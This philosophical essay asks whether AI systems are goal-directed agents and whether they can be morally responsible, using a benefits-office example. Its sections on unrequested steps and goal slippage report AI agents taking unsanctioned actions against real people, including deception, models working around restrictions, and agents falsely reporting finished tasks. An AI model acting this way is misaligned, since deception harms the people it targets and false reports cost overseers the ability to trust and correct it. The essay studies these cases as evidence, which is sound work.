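A thermostat fails the test because it would keep switching the heater on in a cold room even if someone had rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They reason similarly about systems that learn by trial and error from rewards. The training process adapts to a changed environment, but the finished policy generally doesn't, because nobody is updating it any more.

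Language models are hard to classify. Their internal numbers usually stay fixed during use, like the wiring of a finished thermostat. But a user can tell a model in one sentence that two buttons have swapped functions, and it may then press the other one. As with the matchboxes, whether its rule has changed depends on what the observer counts as part of the rule. But it seems natural to say that the model has adapted, as the dispatcher did when the bridge closed. Kenton and colleagues mention ordinary language as an easy way to tell people about such changes.

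They also prove that their procedure correctly identifies the decisions and goals in a system, but the proof needs strong assumptions, including that every agent picks the best available policy after every change. Real mice and language models make mistakes, so successful adaptation is better evidence than a failure to adapt, which may only show that the system misunderstood what had changed.

### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

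Dennett tied beliefs and desires to successful prediction, and MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn his idea into a number. They start with a possible goal and imagine a range of systems that pursue it with different degrees of success, from hopeless to perfect. Each imaginary system behaves as randomly as its level of success allows. They then find the one that best predicts the real system's choices, and measure how much better it predicts them than an assumption of purely random choice:

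goal-directedness = average of [log₂(probability the best model gave to the actual choice) − log₂(1/*n*)]

Here *n* is the number of options. The measure for several decisions is the sum of their scores. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, the amount of information in the result of a fair coin toss.

Suppose a system repeatedly chooses between two options, and only one of them serves the goal. If it picks that option half the time, assuming a goal doesn't improve on assuming coin tosses, and the score is 0 bits. If it picks the option nine times in ten, the best model gives it a probability of 0.9. Each choice that serves the goal then adds log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85 bits, and each choice that doesn't costs about 2.32 bits. The average is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32, or about 0.53 bits. A system that always serves the goal scores log₂(1/0.5), which is exactly 1 bit. (The paper's own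 example is a mouse that goes towards its cheese 80% of the time. It scores 0.19 in the paper's units, which is about 0.28 bits.)

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because "it is avoiding cheese" predicts its behaviour just as well. The measure therefore shows only that the result is unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that the score could be negative for systems that do worse than chance, but they leave it unsigned for simplicity.

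Scores also depend on how hard the goal is to reach by luck. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues used a small grid in which a simulated agent had to reach a goal square without being blown over a cliff. They then enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four along each edge. The best policies scored lower as the goal became easier, because more policies would have done well. This makes sense if the score measures evidence, but it means we can learn little about a system from a low score on an easy task.

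The most serious limit is that any behaviour fits some goal. A clerk who stamps files in a strange order is perfectly pursuing the goal of stamping them in that order. If the tester can choose any goal about the system's own actions, every system that behaves predictably gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues point out that measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it outputs would not be very insightful for this reason. They avoid this by choosing outcomes outside the system, such as where the mouse ends up. The tester still has to pick the right outcomes, and a system that strongly pursues an outcome the tester didn't record can score close to zero.

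A good thermostat gets the highest score on this measure, because "it wants the room at 19 degrees" predicts when it will switch the heater on. It fails Kenton's test because it wouldn't change its behaviour if someone reversed the heater. The prediction measure is based on a system's behaviour in observed conditions, where a fixed routine and something more flexible can produce the same behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that interventions like Kenton's may help separate real goals from spurious ones.

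### Do language models use the abilities they have?

A system can also pursue a goal and fail. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the best player at a poker table, who may lose because of bad cards. Judging her by that evening's results would underrate her. Tests of AI systems have the same problem, because a model that builds a poor tower may lack either the skill or the inclination to build a better one.

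Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

(actual result − result of random choice) / (result with full use of its abilities − result of random choice)

A model that acts at random scores 0, and a model that does as well as it can scores 1, even if it isn't very good.

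In Everitt and colleagues' simplest task, a model has up to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and has to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error of about 10%. The researchers first asked the model only to estimate the height of a block, and recorded its error. They then simulated building 10,000 towers with estimation errors of that size. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. If the simulation predicts that a model could average 17 centimetres and it actually averages 16, it has achieved half of the possible gain over random choice, and scores 0.5.

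They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. In other tasks, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, and then build them while random events changed some of its moves and irrelevant Wikipedia passages interrupted it. Most models scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and both did very well at building despite the interruptions.

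The most common failure was that models gathered information carelessly. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Everitt and colleagues also tried telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", or that its answer didn't matter. The model performed better when encouraged and worse when discouraged, but even with encouragement it did worse than its abilities allowed.

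A score below 1 doesn't show that a model has no goal. Developers often train models to finish promptly and keep their answers short, and Everitt and colleagues note that such training could conflict with patient measuring. The clerk with sixty files made the same trade-off when he used less than his full ability to read evidence, and we would still say he was acting. The tests do show that the models' behaviour was far from random and was related to the goal in the prompt. The ranking of the models also stayed roughly the same from task to task, which suggests that goal-directedness in this sense is a fairly stable property of a model. But all the tasks involved blocks, and developers have since replaced the models tested.

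### A maze, a useless key and a look inside

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, in much more detail. The model saw a maze as text and moved one square at a time towards a goal square. It made more mistakes in larger and more complicated mazes. But rotating or reflecting the maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just relying on a habit such as moving right.

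In another version, a locked door blocked the way, and the model had to fetch a key first. It succeeded in all 100 runs. This is good evidence that the model chose a means to an end, at least when the prompt explained what keys and doors do.

Arghal and colleagues then removed the door and left the key. The model still reached the goal in almost 99% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them, and 75% of its wasted moves took it towards the key. When two routes to the goal were equally short and one had a key on it, the model collected the key about two thirds of the time. The researchers conjecture that it had learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games, and did not consistently suppress the association. So some of what looks like planning in the locked maze may have been attraction to keys. Still, the model ignored the useless key in most runs without the door,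 so it was not simply collecting keys.

Realists about beliefs will want to know what was happening inside the model. Kagan and colleagues also argue that behaviour alone can't establish agency, because quite different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. They propose that a system can be an agent only if its own earlier activity changes how it transforms information. This condition would exclude thermostats, but it doesn't require the system to represent anything or to have a goal.

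Arghal and colleagues looked for representations directly by training probes, small separate programs that try to read information from a model's internal numbers. One probe reconstructed the maze square by square with about 70% accuracy. It usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it often missed walls. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were the best ones available on this imperfect map. About 58% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze made sense on the map, so the model may have been heading for the goal based on an inaccurate picture of the maze.

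Some of those matches must be luck, since there are only four directions to choose from. The real maze also predicted the model's moves slightly better than the reconstructed one did, although the researchers think this is because they reduced an imprecise picture of the maze to a single best guess. They used another probe to predict the model's next moves. After the model had reasoned about the maze, the probe got the next move right 66% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Before the reasoning, the probe got all of the next five moves right in 7.3% of cases, against 0.1% for guessing. These results suggest that the model had some information about a route, although guessing is a weak baseline because a path often continues in the same direction.

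The researchers didn't show that the model uses this map to steer. When they altered the internal numbers at one layer of the network, its choices didn't change. The choices changed only when the researchers intervened in particular places across all the layers at once. A probe can find information that a system contains but doesn't use. An instrumentalist can already say that this model wanted to reach the goal square, but a realist has only evidence that the map exists and still needs evidence that it causes the model's choices.

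### Longer tasks

AI systems now manage much larger tasks than mazes and blocks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives tasks to both people and models and estimates each model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that publicly available models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons on METR's largely software-related tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months.

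The 27 hours are how long the tasks take a person, not how long the model runs, and the model still fails half of the tasks of that length. The exact figure is less certain than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's method by allowing for uncertainty in how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as one person usually differs from another, the time horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

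Models do less well when a task calls for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

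A long time horizon is ambiguous evidence of agency. A completed programming task shows that a model had the skill and kept going for long enough, but not how much each contributed. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) rightly complain that most tests of AI agents mix up agency with intelligence. They propose separately measuring how rigid a system's preferences are, how independently it operates, and how persistently it pursues a goal despite obstacles, though this proposal still needs testing.

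Still, the results are some evidence of goal pursuit. To complete a day's programming work, a system has to detect that its code doesn't run, find the cause and try something else, and each correction has to serve the same assigned result. That makes it hard to maintain that current systems only follow fixed routines, at least in software. The results are weaker evidence about systems in a benefits office, where a wrong decision doesn't produce an error message.

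### Steps that nobody requested

A system that pursues a goal will sometimes take intermediate steps that nobody mentioned. The strongest example from outside small experiments comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities. In August 2026 it disclosed what seven models had done in a cyber-security challenge. It had given them internet access and switched off some misuse filters to see the most they could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AI agents in 10 of the 122 runs took unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations, including attempts to deceive them. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

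According to AISI, the agents did this to complete the task. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone. The challenge was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the intended limits. But other agents behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge as intended. Fourie calls the deception "anecdotal evidence of instrumental goals", meaning goals that nobody programmed but that help achieve an assigned goal. Anthropic also reported in October 2026 that its models had worked around restrictions during tests and internal use.

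This evidence is anecdotal. One model accounted for 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions that AISI counted, and most belonged to a single sustained effort, so the ten runs are not ten independent cases. AISI can't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. It is also unsure when the agents understood they were dealing with the real world, and whether they partly believed they were in a fictional test.

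No one ran Kenton's test on these steps either. To show that the deception was a means to solving the challenge, a researcher would have to stop it from being useful in a safe simulation, for example by making it clear to the agent that deceiving anyone could no longer help. If the agent then stopped, the deception was probably a means. An agent that carried on might have been imitating stories about hackers, just as the model in the maze went after a key when there was no door to open. AISI's explanation seems more likely for a long series of actions that the agent adjusted when people challenged it, but the maze experiment is a reason not to treat every unrequested step as part of a plan.

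### Goals that slip

If these systems pursue goals, they often do so inconsistently. The goal usually comes from a few sentences in a prompt, and small changes to those sentences or their context can change what the system does.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had language models manage a simulated stock portfolio. They told the models to maximise profit, but used news and stakeholder messages to pressure them to invest in low-emission companies instead. They measured drift as the share of money in the wrong stocks, from 0 to 1. Over 30 rounds, GPT-4o-mini drifted, but all the newer models stayed at or very near zero, so by this measure they pursued their assigned goal very steadily.

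Then the researchers let GPT-4o-mini play the first 30 rounds, during which it drifted from the goal, and had a newer model take over with a record of those rounds. Several models that had resisted every message now continued the mistake. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to maximising profit, and GPT-5-mini returned fully only when the instructions stated explicitly that the whole budget counted, including stocks already in the portfolio. Some of the other models seemed to recognise the correct goal but did not pursue it effectively.

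Another version changed the instructions after 15 rounds from maximising profit to minimising emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, either because they hadn't noticed the change or because they gave more weight to what they had been doing. They were still pursuing a goal, since their behaviour fitted one almost perfectly, but it no longer came from the current instructions. Someone who knew only those instructions would have predicted their behaviour incorrectly.

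Persistence also depends on the software around a model. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to collect a set number of valid items or complete a set number of pieces of work, and an outside program checked the count. Agents often stopped early, submitted duplicates, or reported that they had finished when they hadn't. In some settings where agents had to complete pieces of work, those using standard control software completed no tasks, while those using software that kept a list of the remaining work succeeded 25–50% of the time.

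In *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) found something similar in conversation. They ran 15,678 dialogues in which two models tried to bargain, persuade someone to donate, comfort someone or reach a social goal. In some, the models exchanged ordinary messages. In others, they sent each remark through the interface they normally use for tools such as search engines, and kept their earlier reasoning. The models' parameters, goals and available actions were the same in both setups. One model, acting as a buyer, got its target price or better in 13% of negotiations through ordinary messages and 29% through the tool interface, although it could reason before replying in both. The other model's rate rose from 7% to 16%. The gains in donations were much smaller. For the second model, the average donation rose from 67 to 69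 cents out of a possible two dollars.

People are suggestible too, so these results don't by themselves show that AI systems lack goals. A clerk who takes over a colleague's half-finished file may well repeat the colleague's mistake, and reminders and to-do lists also help people persist. But a person who wants her dinner still wants it after someone rewords her instructions at work. The models in these experiments have no comparable goal that shows up whatever the prompt contains, or at least the experiments don't look for one. Everitt and colleagues say explicitly that they measured only the pursuit of goals set in the prompt, not of any goals that training may have produced.

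The results also make it doubtful that the language model should be tested alone. A model that forgets how many items it has collected may, when combined with a program that counts them, pursue the total quite reliably. It would then be more accurate to say that the whole system pursues the total, just as the thermostat could pass Kenton's test only together with its designers.

### What this means for functional agency

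The evidence indicates that some current AI systems meet the functional definition of an agent within tasks that people set them. They choose useful intermediate steps, get round many obstacles, and complete long pieces of work that they could hardly complete by accident. Someone who accepts the functional account therefore has good reason to think that some AI systems are agents of a limited and uneven kind. A defender of the standard account who also agrees with Dennett about beliefs and desires has nearly as much reason to think so.

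It is still unclear whether anything inside these systems plays the causal role that realists require of beliefs and desires, or how far the results from software, mazes and simulated markets apply to offices where success is hard to check. None of these experiments shows a system choosing its own final goal, although most functional accounts don't require that.

The general finding doesn't settle whether the AI agent in the benefits office is one of these systems. The office could learn more by running a copy on 100 old claims in which refusal is the quickest way to close the file but the evidence supports payment. If the copy recommends refusal in 90 of them, it scores about 0.53 bits per claim for the goal of closing files quickly. It gets the same unsigned score for the goal of paying people what they are owed, because in these claims the option that serves one goal always defeats the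 other. The office therefore also has to check which option the copy usually recommended.

Next, the office could tell the copy that the fourteen-day limit no longer applies. If the copy starts waiting for missing documents, its refusals were probably a way of meeting the deadline. If it keeps refusing on day fourteen, it is more likely following a routine, or it may have missed the change. Since wording and control software make so much difference, the office would need to repeat the test whenever it rewrote the prompt or updated the system.

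## Does being an agent make a system morally responsible?

Being an agent does not make a system morally responsible. A cat that wants the neighbour's canary will wait until the kitchen is empty, try the window if the door is closed, and give up once someone moves the cage out of reach. It easily passes the informal test for pursuing a goal, but no sensible person thinks it does wrong if it catches the canary. The same is true of the toddler who hides a parent's keys, and if her parents tell her off, it is mainly to teach her. Brey (2014) adds that people don't normally hold adults responsible if they can't tell right from wrong. So even if the AI agent in the benefits office really does pursue the goal of closing files, that alone makes it no more responsible than the cat.

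List and Pettit have proposed three conditions that an agent must meet before anyone can fittingly hold it responsible for a choice:

- It faces a morally significant choice, one in which it may do good or harm.
- It can understand the options and judge them right or wrong, and it has access to the evidence it needs for this.
- It controls which option it takes.

The cat fails the second condition. Its owner can shut it indoors but can't give it a reason to spare the canary or ask it to justify itself. Pettit calls agents "conversable" if people can reason with them in this way. In a later version of the conditions, List separates the capacity for moral judgement from the information needed for a particular judgement. A nurse who injects the wrong drug because a factory mislabelled the bottle has the capacity but lacks the information, so she has a good excuse.

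In *Minds that speak assume responsibility for what they do*, Pettit connects these conditions with the practice of criticising people. A critic assumes that the other person shares the relevant values, will understand the charge, and could have done what those values require.

### The three conditions in the benefits office

The recommendation to refuse the café worker's claim was plainly morally significant. The clerk's signature doesn't change that, since advising someone to do harm can be wrong too. It is less clear that the AI agent faced a choice. If it runs a routine that recommends refusal whenever the payslip field is empty, it chooses only in the sense that a ticket barrier does. If it compares different ways of closing a file, as some current systems seem able to do, it meets the first condition.

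The control condition applies to the recommendation, not the final decision. Nothing forced the AI agent to recommend refusal on day fourteen, because a recommendation to pay would have closed the file just as quickly. But blame also requires that the failure was due to the agent, which Pettit explains in terms of how it used a capacity it had. If the office's records show that the AI agent accepted an employer's letter in nineteen of the last twenty files like this one, the refusal looks like a lapse, much like the clerk's. If it has never connected such a letter with the request for payslips, it probably couldn't have done better with this file.

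Understanding is the hardest condition to assess. The AI agent had the information, because the letter was in the file and the office's rules allow it. A language model can write a sensible paragraph on why it would be unfair to refuse someone whose employer has confirmed her wages. But List requires an agent both to make moral judgements and to respond appropriately to them. A system that writes the paragraph and then recommends refusing the next identical claim doesn't meet the second requirement.

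The office could test this by objecting to a copy's recommendations, sometimes for a good reason, such as that the rules accept the letter, and sometimes for a bad one, such as that the claimant was rude on the phone and deserves to wait. A copy that changes its recommendation every time is yielding to pressure. If it changes its recommendation only for good objections, including ones in unfamiliar wording, it is at least behaving as if it could tell good objections from bad ones.

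In the Oxford doctoral thesis *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) examines whether existing large language models and systems that learn from rewards have the capacities that moral agency requires. Semler concludes that they have only minimal moral competence and lack both moral understanding and responsiveness to moral reasons. Semler also denies that they act intentionally or have mental states, whether having a belief means being predictable in a certain way or having a real internal representation.

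The thesis dates from January 2025, and METR's later results on long programming tasks make the part about prediction harder to defend. But those results are weak evidence about moral understanding. The benefits system could become much faster at closing files without getting better at recognising an unfair refusal.

### Correction without blame

Floridi and Sanders agree that blaming a program would be ridiculous, but they think it can still be morally evaluated. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, they use "moral agent" broadly, for anything whose actions can cause good or evil, and call such an agent "accountable" for the good or evil it causes. This is much weaker than accountability in Bovens's sense. To be responsible as well, an agent would need the right intentional states.

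The paper's human example is Oedipus, who tried hard not to kill his father and did it anyway. He was the source of the evil, although he wasn't to blame for it. A search-and-rescue dog that finds a lost walker is the source of something good, even if the dog is only playing a game.

Floridi and Sanders then define good and evil by a threshold. People decide what to measure and how much error they will tolerate, and an agent is good if it stays within that limit and evil if it doesn't. If the benefits office tolerated wrongful refusals in 1% of claims, a system that wrongly refused 9 claimants in 1,000 would be good, and one that wrongly refused 12 would be evil. That is a reasonable way to check quality, but even the "good" system would harm the nine claimants it wrongly refused.

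The penalties suggested for an artificial agent roughly parallel those for people. Its overseers can monitor and modify it, move it to a disconnected part of the network, or delete it without keeping a backup. They can do this without first deciding whether the agent deserves a penalty. Once someone found the fault that made the AI agent overlook the employer's letter, the office could repair it that day, even if the argument over whom to blame lasted a year.

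Critics reply that this changes what "moral agency" means. According to *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, the concept is tied to being answerable for one's behaviour under moral standards. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri (2026), in *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory*, argue that a system for hiring or medical diagnosis can have morally important effects without understanding justice or harm. They accept that such systems play a moral role but deny that this makes them moral agents. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* argues that if a table of rules controls a program and the program can't modify the table, then the program isn't a moral agent and its designer bears full responsibility for what it does.

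Floridi and Sanders can answer that people often evaluate behaviour morally without assigning responsibility, as parents do with children too young to blame. Floridi and Sanders also admit that their view has a "cost", which is that many more things count as moral agents. It isn't obvious what the view gains in return. They compare re-engineering a harmful program to building higher banks along a river, which doesn't punish the river. But engineers can raise the banks without calling the river a moral agent, and the office can repair or disconnect its software without calling it one either. The proposal is sound advice about dealing with harmful systems, but it doesn't settle whether those systems are responsible.

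Semler draws a different distinction, between agents that can act wrongly and agents that can also be responsible for what they do. Acting wrongly takes more than causing harm, so the first group is much smaller than the class of moral agents in Floridi and Sanders's sense. A five-year-old who cheats her sister at cards might belong to the first group. Semler thinks existing AI systems belong to neither group.

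### Blaming something that feels nothing

The philosopher P. F. Strawson argued that holding people responsible is largely a matter of attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, which respond to the good or ill will that others show us. If a stranger treads on a man's hand by accident, it may hurt as much as a deliberate act, but the man won't resent it in the same way. Some of Strawson's successors add that when we resent someone, we demand a response from them. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, describes one such view, on which the point of blame is to make offenders realise what they have done. The café worker could write the AI agent a furious letter, and it might send a well-worded apology, but presumably it wouldn't realise what it had done.

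Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that moral understanding requires feeling. On this view, algorithms resemble philosophers' zombies because they do some of what people do without experiencing anything. Véliz holds that nobody can understand what it means to inflict pain without having felt pain. The benefits system might list "avoid hardship" with a weight of 0.7 and "close files on time" with a weight of 0.9. In Véliz's view, it wouldn't value either of them because it feels nothing, and a being that doesn't value anything can't act for moral reasons.

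Courtenage has two replies. The first is that consciousness isn't enough for responsibility, since young children and people with dementia are conscious and we don't normally blame them. This doesn't answer Véliz, who says that feeling is necessary, not that it is sufficient. The second is that people blame and boycott companies while knowing that a company feels nothing. This reply is stronger, but a company has people in it who can feel ashamed. The philosopher Stephanie Collins accepts corporate responsibility for roughly this reason and denies that machines can be responsible.

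A more promising reply is that someone can understand a harm without having suffered it. People born unable to feel physical pain can still learn that breaking someone's arm hurts and why it is wrong. The clerk can see that a wrongful refusal may put the claimant behind with her rent, even if he has never been behind with his own. If moral understanding consists in recognising such reasons, weighing them and explaining the result, a machine might have it without feeling anything. Semler defends the general conclusion that moral agency doesn't require consciousness. Pettit's account of criticism also seems to allow this, since it mentions understanding and control but not feeling.

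The example has a limit, because people who can't feel pain have still been frightened, lonely and disappointed. Véliz could say that these experiences teach them why harm matters, and that a being with no feelings would know only that people object to harm. We can't settle this by watching how a system behaves, since a moral zombie would behave just as a person does.

Semler concedes that artificial moral agents without consciousness could not play certain roles in the moral community, even if they were fully responsible. Some of these roles may require remorse. Such a system could perhaps give the claimant a truthful explanation and a corrected decision, but it could not feel sorry for what it had done.

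### Punishing a machine

In a 2007 paper on autonomous weapons, Robert Sparrow argued that we can't hold a machine responsible because we can't punish it. The office can delete the benefits system, but deletion isn't a punishment unless something matters to the system.

Courtenage thinks this takes too narrow a view of punishment. Courts fine companies, although a company doesn't experience paying a fine. But a fine takes away money that the company would have used for its own purposes. The nearest equivalent for the AI agent might be to cut its permissions so that it closed fewer files, and it is hard to say whether that would be a penalty or just maintenance. Even if the threat of a cut improved the agent's behaviour, that wouldn't be enough to make it morally responsible. Spraying a cat with water may keep it off the table without making it blameworthy when it jumps up.

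Being to blame and being punishable seem to be different things. A man who confesses on his deathbed to an old murder is still to blame, though he will die before any court can punish him. Sparrow could answer that punishment would have meant something to him when he was younger. That is true, but the reason is that he could suffer, be afraid or feel regret. The argument from punishment therefore depends on the argument from feeling and doesn't add much to it.

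### Values that somebody else put there

A sheepdog acts even though its goals come from a farmer, but the source of an agent's values may matter more for blame than for agency. Courtenage imagines that X wants Z to suffer and uses Y to bring it about. In one version, X is ready to stop Y from doing anything that would spare Z, but never has to intervene, because Y empties Z's bank account for his own reasons. Y is still responsible. In the other version, X secretly alters Y's mind so that Y can't conceive of doing anything except harming Z. Y does what he wants, but he has an excuse because X gave him that want. The philosopher Robert Kane calls this covert nonconstraining control.

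Courtenage argues that every machine is always in the second position, because its designers decide what goals it pursues and how it ranks its options. Making some of its choices random wouldn't change this, since the designers would also have built in the randomness and the instruction to follow it. Letting it rewrite its own code wouldn't help either, because it would judge each change by standards from its original design. Companies have designers too, but their members bring in values that the founders never chose, and Courtenage thinks this is enough to make companies responsible.

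The argument about rewriting code seems to count against human responsibility too, since people also reconsider their values by standards they got mostly from parents and teachers. List treats how much responsibility the designers bear as an open question in each case. Courtenage concedes that a sufficiently general design might leave a machine free enough to be responsible. His example is a robot with the broad goal of making people happy, which must learn from them how to do it. He doesn't say how general the design would have to be.

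Language models may be closer to this robot than to the face-recognition software that Courtenage mostly has in mind. He says a design must assure its makers that the machine will achieve their goal. The developers of language models have no such assurance, as the deceptions in AISI's cyber-security challenge showed. But a habit that training produced by accident is no more the system's own than one its developers intended. It would matter more if a system could examine its values and change them for good reasons. Formosa and colleagues think mature people can do this and current AI systems can't. So the manipulation argument gives some reason to excuse current systems, but it doesn't rule out a responsible machine.

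If Hakli and Mäkelä are right that collectives are no more morally responsible than robots, nobody can use companies as a precedent for morally responsible artificial systems. List partly relies on this precedent. He points to companies with compliance departments and ethics committees, which can judge a plan to be wrong and drop it, and he sees no reason in principle why an artificial system couldn't do the same.

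But List's argument doesn't depend on companies. If a system can judge its options, has the information it needs and controls what it does, a critic who denies that it is morally responsible has to name a further condition that it fails. The most likely candidates are the capacity to feel and a history free of manipulation. The critic could also say that a company's moral judgement is only its members' judgement at work, so a machine has no source for such judgement. List replies that a machine's ability to make moral judgements could depend on a different mechanism, though he doesn't claim that anyone has built one.

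### What better systems would and wouldn't change

Whether a system has the relevant information, controls its choices and responds to moral reasons is an empirical question, and engineers can try to improve all three. List describes two ways of building in moral judgement. Developers can program explicit constraints, for instance that the AI agent must never recommend refusal while a document in the file is unread. Such a rule is easy to check, but nobody can write one for every kind of unfairness. Alternatively, developers can train the system on many past cases, each labelled with the decision judged right. The system may then handle cases that nobody thought of, but this is harder to verify in advance.

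Either method could get more claimants their money without showing that the system understands why they should have it. Semler considers this a reason not to delegate moral decisions to such systems, even accurate ones, because mere behavior would replace what should be a moral action. That seems too strong for the café worker's claim. The rules entitled her to the money, and she would surely prefer a correct payment from an unthinking process to a wrongful refusal from a person. The argument is stronger when a claim falls outside the rules and the office must decide whether to make an exception. A claimant might then reasonably want somebody to have thought about her situation, whatever the decision.

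Suppose engineers built a system that noticed the employer's letter, explained why refusal would be unfair, held to that judgement under pressure and changed its mind only for good reasons. List and Semler could accept it as responsible, since neither requires it to feel anything. Véliz would deny that it was responsible unless there was reason to think it had feelings. Courtenage would want to know how far its designers had fixed its values in advance. They would disagree about what responsibility requires even if they all agreed about what the system could do.

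## Who answers when an AI system takes part in a harmful decision?

Even if the AI agent in the benefits office can't be to blame for the wrongful refusal, the café worker can still ask which people are to blame. She may find that nobody is, because everyone involved can truthfully say they didn't foresee the mistake. Or she may settle on the clerk too easily, because the clerk's name is on the letter.

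### An argument that nobody is responsible

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, begins with how people ordinarily assign responsibility for simple devices. If a man burns his house down with a normal candle, he is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Instructions for use, even unwritten ones, tell the user what a device will do, and so pass control of it from the maker to the user. Matthias thinks that machines that learn break this arrangement:

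1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they know the relevant facts and have enough control over it.
2. Some machines keep learning after they leave the factory, so neither the maker nor the user can predict or control what they will do in a particular case.
3. It is therefore unjust to hold anyone responsible for what such a machine does in that case.

One of Matthias's examples is a group of lifts in an office tower that learn by trial and error where to wait. When a conference fills the 34th floor for a week, idle lifts should learn to wait there, then stop the week after. They have to try some patterns that turn out worse in order to find better ones, so mistakes are part of how they work and not a sign of bad workmanship. In the example, the lifts leave an executive stranded for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The programmer may be able to prove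 that waiting times will improve in the long run, but can't predict what the lifts will do at a given moment. Matthias doesn't think society can realistically give up such machines, so he concludes that there will be harms for which nobody is responsible.

Language models fit the second premise slightly differently, because they usually don't learn while a customer uses them. But Matthias also points out that nobody can read what a neural network has learned. People can only test it on examples, and good results on a thousand letters don't guarantee the right result on the next.

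The weak point in Matthias's argument is that responsibility doesn't usually require anyone to predict the particular case. A caterer who leaves chicken salad in the sun all afternoon doesn't know which guest will fall ill, or whether any will. If someone does, he is still to blame, because he could foresee the danger and could have refrigerated the food. Matthias sets statistical knowledge aside because knowing how well 97% of lifts perform is no guarantee against errors. That is true, but the caterer is to blame even though he had no guarantee about the outcome either.

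Matthias does allow that a maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. He treats this as separate from responsibility for what the lifts did. That seems right, but he has still conceded a great deal, because the café worker would mainly want to establish that the benefits office knew its software sometimes missed evidence and used it without a proper check.

### Blameless accidents and the four gaps

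Some harms will occur even if everyone takes reasonable care, but that isn't new. Matthias describes a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking twenty minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss.

The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller use a similar point to play down the responsibility gap. Bridges sometimes collapse through no one's fault, and people accept this as long as engineers have made the risk as low as is feasible, both overall and for each person exposed to it. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that the argument comes close to assuming its conclusion, because lawyers are still arguing over what reasonable care means for AI, whereas engineers know what it means for a bridge. This is a good objection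 in difficult cases, but it doesn't help an office that never checked any of its refusals, since that would fall short of any plausible standard.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also think that "the responsibility gap" is really four problems:

| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone whom others can fairly blame | Everyone has an excuse for overlooking the employer's letter |
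| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own reasons to those affected | The clerk can't tell the claimant why the summary left out her letter |
| Public accountability | A public body that can explain itself to a forum | A tribunal asks how the system works, and the contractor calls this a trade secret |
| Active responsibility | People who see preventing harm as their job, and are able to do it | The developer and the office each assume that the other has tested unusual documents |

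Matthias's argument concerns only culpability, and none of the four gaps requires a machine that learns. Large organisations have long had what political theorists call the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. AI involves even more people and makes some steps harder to explain. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite research on how software moved discretion from caseworkers whom citizens could meet to programmers and data analysts they never see. They also cite the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, who found that private contractors could not or would not explain errors in the systems some US states used to allocate welfare.

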